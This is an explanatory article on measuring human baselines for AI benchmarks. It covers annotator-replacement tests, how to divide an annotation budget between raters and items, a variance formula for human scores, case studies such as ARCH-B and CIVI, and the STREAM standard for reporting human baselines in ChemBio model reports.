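Suppose annotators A and B and the model say that a clip contains hesitation, but annotator C says it doesn't. If C is removed, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and C agrees with neither, so the model wins. If A is removed, A and the model each agree with one of the two remaining annotators, so they tie. The procedure repeats this comparison for every item and annotator, then tests whether the model's advantage over each annotator is statistically significant. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

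The test checks whether a model can replace a human annotator. It allows the model to do slightly worse than the annotator because the model costs less, so passing doesn't show that the model is better than people. At least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on nine of ten datasets.

Ravi and colleagues already have most of the data for such a comparison. Five people labeled the same 313 video clips, so each could be scored against the other four. Models that labeled those clips could be scored against the same groups of four. This would avoid comparing a person with a reference they had no part in making. Because the test measures agreement, a model that predicts the most common opinion could still beat someone whose unusual interpretation is reasonable.

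### Why the human score is not a ceiling

Ravi and colleagues call the average "one human perspective" and decline to treat it as a ceiling or rank it against models. The raters who produced the reference labels watched whole videos, usually 30 seconds to three minutes long, while those in the human test received only short clips. Someone who heard the question before a pause may read the pause as hesitation, which someone who didn't hear the question could miss. People given the full videos might therefore score higher.

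Overlap between the people in the human test and those who made the reference labels could also have raised the score. Ravi and colleagues have not ruled out this overlap. Anyone who did both jobs could have remembered a recording or judged it the same way again.

The human average also covers a different mix of clips from the full video test. The raters labeled 452 video clips between them, but the average includes only the 313 that all five completed. About 26% of those have no signal, compared with 47% of the full test. Since the raters reported a signal in more than half of the signal-free clips, they would probably have scored lower on the full test. The best general-purpose model scored 40.9 on the full test, so its two-point lead over the raters doesn't show which is better.

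The 38.9 is also an average of individual scores. Taking a vote among the five raters would remove some of their individual mistakes, and giving them the full recordings would remove the difference in context. Both changes together would give a better estimate of how closely people can reproduce the reference labels, but a ceiling for the short clips would have to be measured on people who saw only those clips.

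## Choosing the number of raters and items, and reporting the result

The human tests on Social Signal Bench used few raters and clips from few recordings, and both made the scores imprecise. A team with a fixed budget often has to choose between more raters and more items. If it can pay for 1,000 answers, it can ask five people about 200 items each or 20 people about 50 items each.

### A simulation of annotation budgets

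*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studies a similar trade-off. It examines how researchers should divide a budget between items and raters per item to find out which of two models answers more like people do.

They started from existing collections of human ratings. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments, DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The Jobs data consist of 2,000 tweets about work, with three questions about each. The simulation works roughly as follows:

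1. Fit a statistical model to the ratings in one dataset.
2. Use it to generate K human answers for each of N items.
3. Generate K answers per item from model A, which answers exactly as the people do, and from model B, whose answers are distorted by a set amount.
4. Score both models against the simulated people and test whether A's lead is statistically significant.

Model A is better by design, so a good division of the budget reliably detects its lead. Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 answers, with up to 500 raters per item.

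The best division depended on how they scored the models. Suppose that 60% of people call a comment toxic, while model A calls it toxic in 62% of its answers and model B in 95%. The majority label is "toxic" in all three cases, so a score that uses only that label counts both models as correct. *Total variation* compares the percentages themselves, so A is off by 2 points and B by 35.

The table gives the smallest budget that detected model A's lead, and the number of raters that produced the lowest p-value at that budget. Fewer raters might also have detected the lead.

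| Dataset | Scored on the majority label | Scored on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 answers, 1 per item | 1,000 answers, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 answers, 1 per item | 500 answers, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 answers, 2 per item | 1,000 answers, 140 per item |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 answers, 1 per item | 250 answers, 40 per item |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 answers, 100 per item | 250 answers, 240 per item |

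For the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five. The exception was the third Jobs question, which has 12 possible answers, so one person's answer is probably a poor guide to the most common one.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items when the goal is to find the majority label and adding raters when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. They write that measuring the spread often requires more than ten raters per item, but that about 1,000 answers in total can be enough.

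That total is a poor guide to how many answers a benchmark needs. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 answers cover only eight comments, and the answers budgeted for the third Jobs question cover a single tweet. Samples this small may be enough to separate two simulated models, but eight comments are too few to check whether a real model handles the range of things people write.

More raters also don't always help. In one simulation with 2,500 answers about toxicity, the better model came out ahead on total variation 86% of the time with one rater per comment, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. It came out ahead on accuracy against the majority label 86% of the time with one rater but only 56% with 25. The simulated models also give K answers per item, and taking a vote among them removes many of the weaker model's random errors, which lets it catch up.

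The simulation treats answers to different items as unrelated, although real raters carry their habits from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by the same group, resamples real ratings instead of generating them from a fitted model. When it kept each batch of comments rated by the same people together, the total number of answers needed for the majority label on the Toxicity data rose from 500 to 2,500.

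The follow-up also weakens the advice to add items rather than raters for the majority label. One rater per item was still best on the Toxicity data, but 40 was best on DICES and 100 on D3code. The choice between fitted and real ratings seems to matter about as much as the choice of score. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their recommendations by collecting new data.

These studies concern labels for judging models, so their advice only partly applies to human baselines. In the simulation, the budget goes toward collecting the reference answers that models have to match. A human baseline usually has reference answers already, so the budget goes toward collecting human answers to score against them. The aim is then to measure the human score precisely rather than to rank two models.

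The advice does apply when researchers want to know how people do on each item, for example to check whether the same items are hard for a model. If half of all people would get an item right, the share of raters who get it right has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 11 with 20.

### The variance of a human score

For the average human score, a simple formula shows what each extra rater or item contributes. Suppose every rater answers every item. Each answer then reflects the overall average, how easy the item is, how good the rater is, and a leftover part that includes lapses, luck and particular items that suit particular people. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

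variance of the mean score ≈ item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

N is the number of items and K the number of raters. The standard error is the square root of the total. Adding items reduces the first and third terms but leaves the second unchanged, so even 10,000 items cannot make up for having only three raters.

In Hillis and Schartz's terminology for radiology, treating the raters as fixed removes the second term, and treating the items as fixed removes the first.

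If people average 75% on a test, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 75 × 25 = 1,875 squared percentage points. If items vary with a standard deviation of 25 points (a variance of 625) and raters differ less, with a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9), the residual variance is 1,875 − 625 − 9 = 1,241.

With 200 items and five raters, the variance of the mean is 625/200 + 9/5 + 1,241/1,000 = 6.2, so the standard error is 2.5 points. With 50 items and 20 raters, the variance is 625/50 + 9/20 + 1,241/1,000 = 14.2, so the standard error is 3.8 points. Here it is better to have more items than more raters.

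If raters differ more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the order reverses. This could happen if a panel mixes specialists with beginners.

| Standard error of the mean score | 200 items, 5 raters | 50 items, 20 raters | 200 items, 20 raters, 50 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' standard deviation 3 points | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Raters' standard deviation 12 points | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

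The first two designs have the same residual term because both use 1,000 answers. The first is better when the items' standard deviation is more than √10, or about 3.2, times the raters'. In this example, the two designs are equally good when the raters' standard deviation is 7.9 points. On FriendBench, pairs of speakers varied six to seven times as much as raters did, so by this formula, the design with more items would be better.

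For any budget of B answers, the best number of raters is

K = √B × (raters' standard deviation / items' standard deviation)

With 1,000 answers, this gives about four raters when their standard deviation is 3 points and about 15 when it is 12.

But researchers can often do better by giving each of 20 raters a different selection of 50 items, as the last column of the table shows. The same 1,000 answers then cover 200 items with five answers each, so the score benefits from both the larger panel and the larger set of items. Each person also answers fewer items than in a test of all 200, which could tire people enough to lower their scores. The drawback is that researchers have to recruit more people and balance the selections, as FriendBench did with its overlapping blocks.

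The formula applies to individual accuracy, not to a majority vote. With a vote, the number of raters per item changes the quantity being measured, since a vote of 20 is usually more accurate than a vote of five. The two 1,000-answer designs would then measure different quantities, so comparing their standard errors would be of little use.

Researchers rarely know the three variances in advance, but they can estimate them from a pilot in which every rater answers the same items. The variance of the raters' scores is approximately the rater variance plus 1/N of the residual variance. The variance of the items' scores is the item variance plus 1/K of the residual variance. The rater, item and residual variances should add up to the variance of a single answer.

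For example, suppose five people answer 40 pilot items and average 75%. The observed standard deviation is 7 points across the raters' scores and 30 points across the items' scores. Solving the three equations gives standard deviations of about 4 points for raters and 26 for items. Much of the observed difference between the raters was therefore luck, and the formula gives about five raters for 1,000 answers. An estimate of rater variance from five people is very rough, though, so it would be safer to recruit more.

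### What benchmarks did in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 distributed their human answers across raters and items in nearly opposite ways. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested whether people and models could recognize the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about government services in Australia, Canada and the United States, such as who qualifies for a child care subsidy.

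| | ARCH-B | CIVI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that people answered | All 354 | 150 of 4,097 |
| Human answers per question | 16 to 18 | 5 |
| Questions per session or person | 10 | 150 |
| Average human score | 35.4% | 92.7% |
| Best model on the same questions | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Participants | US adults from an online platform | Volunteers the researchers knew |
| Pay | $2 per session | None |

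ARCH-B's human score comes from 5,830 answers in 583 sessions. The paper gives no confidence interval for it. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 points. Allowing for differences between people and between questions might double that, but it would still be much smaller than the model's lead of 48.5 points.

Participants' effort is a greater source of uncertainty than sampling. Parikh and García del Castillo y López paid people for finishing rather than for correct answers, and note that the low score may reflect limited attention as well as inexperience with architectural drawings. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If half of the participants had guessed, the others would have averaged about 46%. The others would have matched the best model only if more than 80% of participants had guessed, so inattention alone is unlikely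 to explain the gap.

When people were asked which of four photographs showed a different building, they were right 21.6% of the time, which is below the 25% expected by chance. ARCH-B uses wrong options that look similar to the right one, and most of its questions are ones that at least two of four screening models had missed. Some of the photographs may therefore lead people to the same wrong answer, in which case a majority vote would do no better than the average person.

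Two researchers also checked every question and kept it only if they could identify a single correct answer. That suggests careful people with suitable training could score well above 35%. The ARCH-B baseline shows that the best models beat untrained online participants, but it gives little evidence of how well architects would do.

CIVI's human score comes from only 750 answers by five participants, who could use a search engine and take as long as they liked. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and an answer was scored as correct only if it included every correct option and no others.

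All five participants answered the same questions, so the variance formula applies directly. Their scores had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Squaring this and dividing by five gives 1.9, which covers both the rater and the residual terms. The item term is at most the variance of a single answer divided by 150, or 4.5. Together, these give a standard error of at most about 2.5 points and a 95% margin of about 5. The margin could be somewhat larger, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much people vary.

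The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, trailed by 15.3 points on the same 150 questions. Its score is also uncertain, and the margin of error for the difference would be roughly eight points if the two sets of errors were independent. The gap was large enough to establish with five people that this group was ahead of the model. Five people are too few to describe the public, especially as the researchers recruited them from their personal networks.

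Liu and colleagues also avoided the mismatched test subsets that weaken the SuperGLUE comparisons by reporting each model's score on both the 150 questions and the full benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed only from 78.3% to 77.3%, but GPT-5.4-mini rose from 57.2% to 60.7% and Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60.2% to 56.7%, which reversed their order. Rescoring takes almost no work when the models' answers already exist.

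The conditions still differed in that the models were limited to three rounds of searches and ten opened pages, while people had no such limits. The comparison therefore shows what people can achieve with plenty of time, and the extra searching may explain part of their lead.

Detecting a small gap takes a much larger test than detecting a large one. In a study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, people averaged 77.6% on text-embedding tasks and the best model averaged 80.1%. (An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.) A gap of 2.5 points can be distinguished from zero at the usual 95% level only if its standard error is below about 1.3 points.

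With the variances from the example above and similar raters, ten people would each need to answer about 1,000 items to reach that precision. This ignores the uncertainty in the model's score. If the claim covers only the exact items tested, the item term drops out and about 170 items would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide, because embedding benchmarks usually average several kinds of score, including correlations. But they suggest that a lead of 2.5 points is weak evidence that a model is better than people at such tasks in general, unless the test was very large.

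### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can make these calculations only if researchers report how they tested people. In safety testing, a wrong baseline can also affect decisions. AI developers publish *model reports* on new systems, which often cite tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If the experts in the human test were rushed or poorly motivated, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is, while unusually good experts may make a dangerous model look safe.

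*STREAM (ChemBio)* has three criteria for evaluations that include a human baseline. Each has a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and anything that could bias the sample |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
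| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How participants were motivated, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |

If the participants are experts, the report has to name their fields and describe their education or experience, because "expert" is vague on its own. All of this has to appear in the model report, even if another organization tested them and published the details elsewhere. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be impractical or uninformative, and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts.

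Even a respectable baseline can be imprecise. In an invented example from the standard, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be eight points above their average but still inside the interval.

The criteria measure the quality of the reporting rather than of the test, so a developer could earn full credit for a baseline of three unsuitable people by describing them accurately. The standard also leaves the choice of uncertainty measure largely to the developer, so an interval that treats the raters as fixed could qualify. Reporting the spread between people and the spread between items separately, along with the number of answers per item, would be more informative. Readers could then work out whether variation between people or between items limits the precision.

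None of the three criteria is specific to chemistry or biology. CIVI's paper already reports much of the information they cover, including how the researchers found the participants, what resources the participants had, how much their scores varied and how the models did on the same questions.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write the standard, compared three model reports with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and came out before the standard. Two of the researchers independently graded most of the evaluations, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

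Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, which cover much more than human baselines, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Individual evaluations met fewer. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4.

The o3, Opus 4 and Gemini reports all included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory procedures. The o3 and Opus 4 reports gave human scores for it without confidence intervals, while the Gemini report gave confidence intervals without human scores. No single report gave readers enough information to judge whether the model was ahead of the experts.

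The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological benchmarks, so the chart showed that the model had improved but not whether it had reached the level of experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from earlier papers to the chart. The model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

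Reed and colleagues point out that one of the added comparisons, on the virology test, used different formats for the experts and Gemini. The experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one, so their scores can't be compared directly. The format can change scores considerably. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in the easier format, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% in the harder one. The easier format had therefore hidden a difference between the two models. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but most of the drop probably comes from the format.

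Developers could easily fill some of these gaps by copying the expert scores that had already been published and noting any differences in the test. Three reports from 2025 can't show how developers report human baselines now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommend repeating the comparison for newer models.
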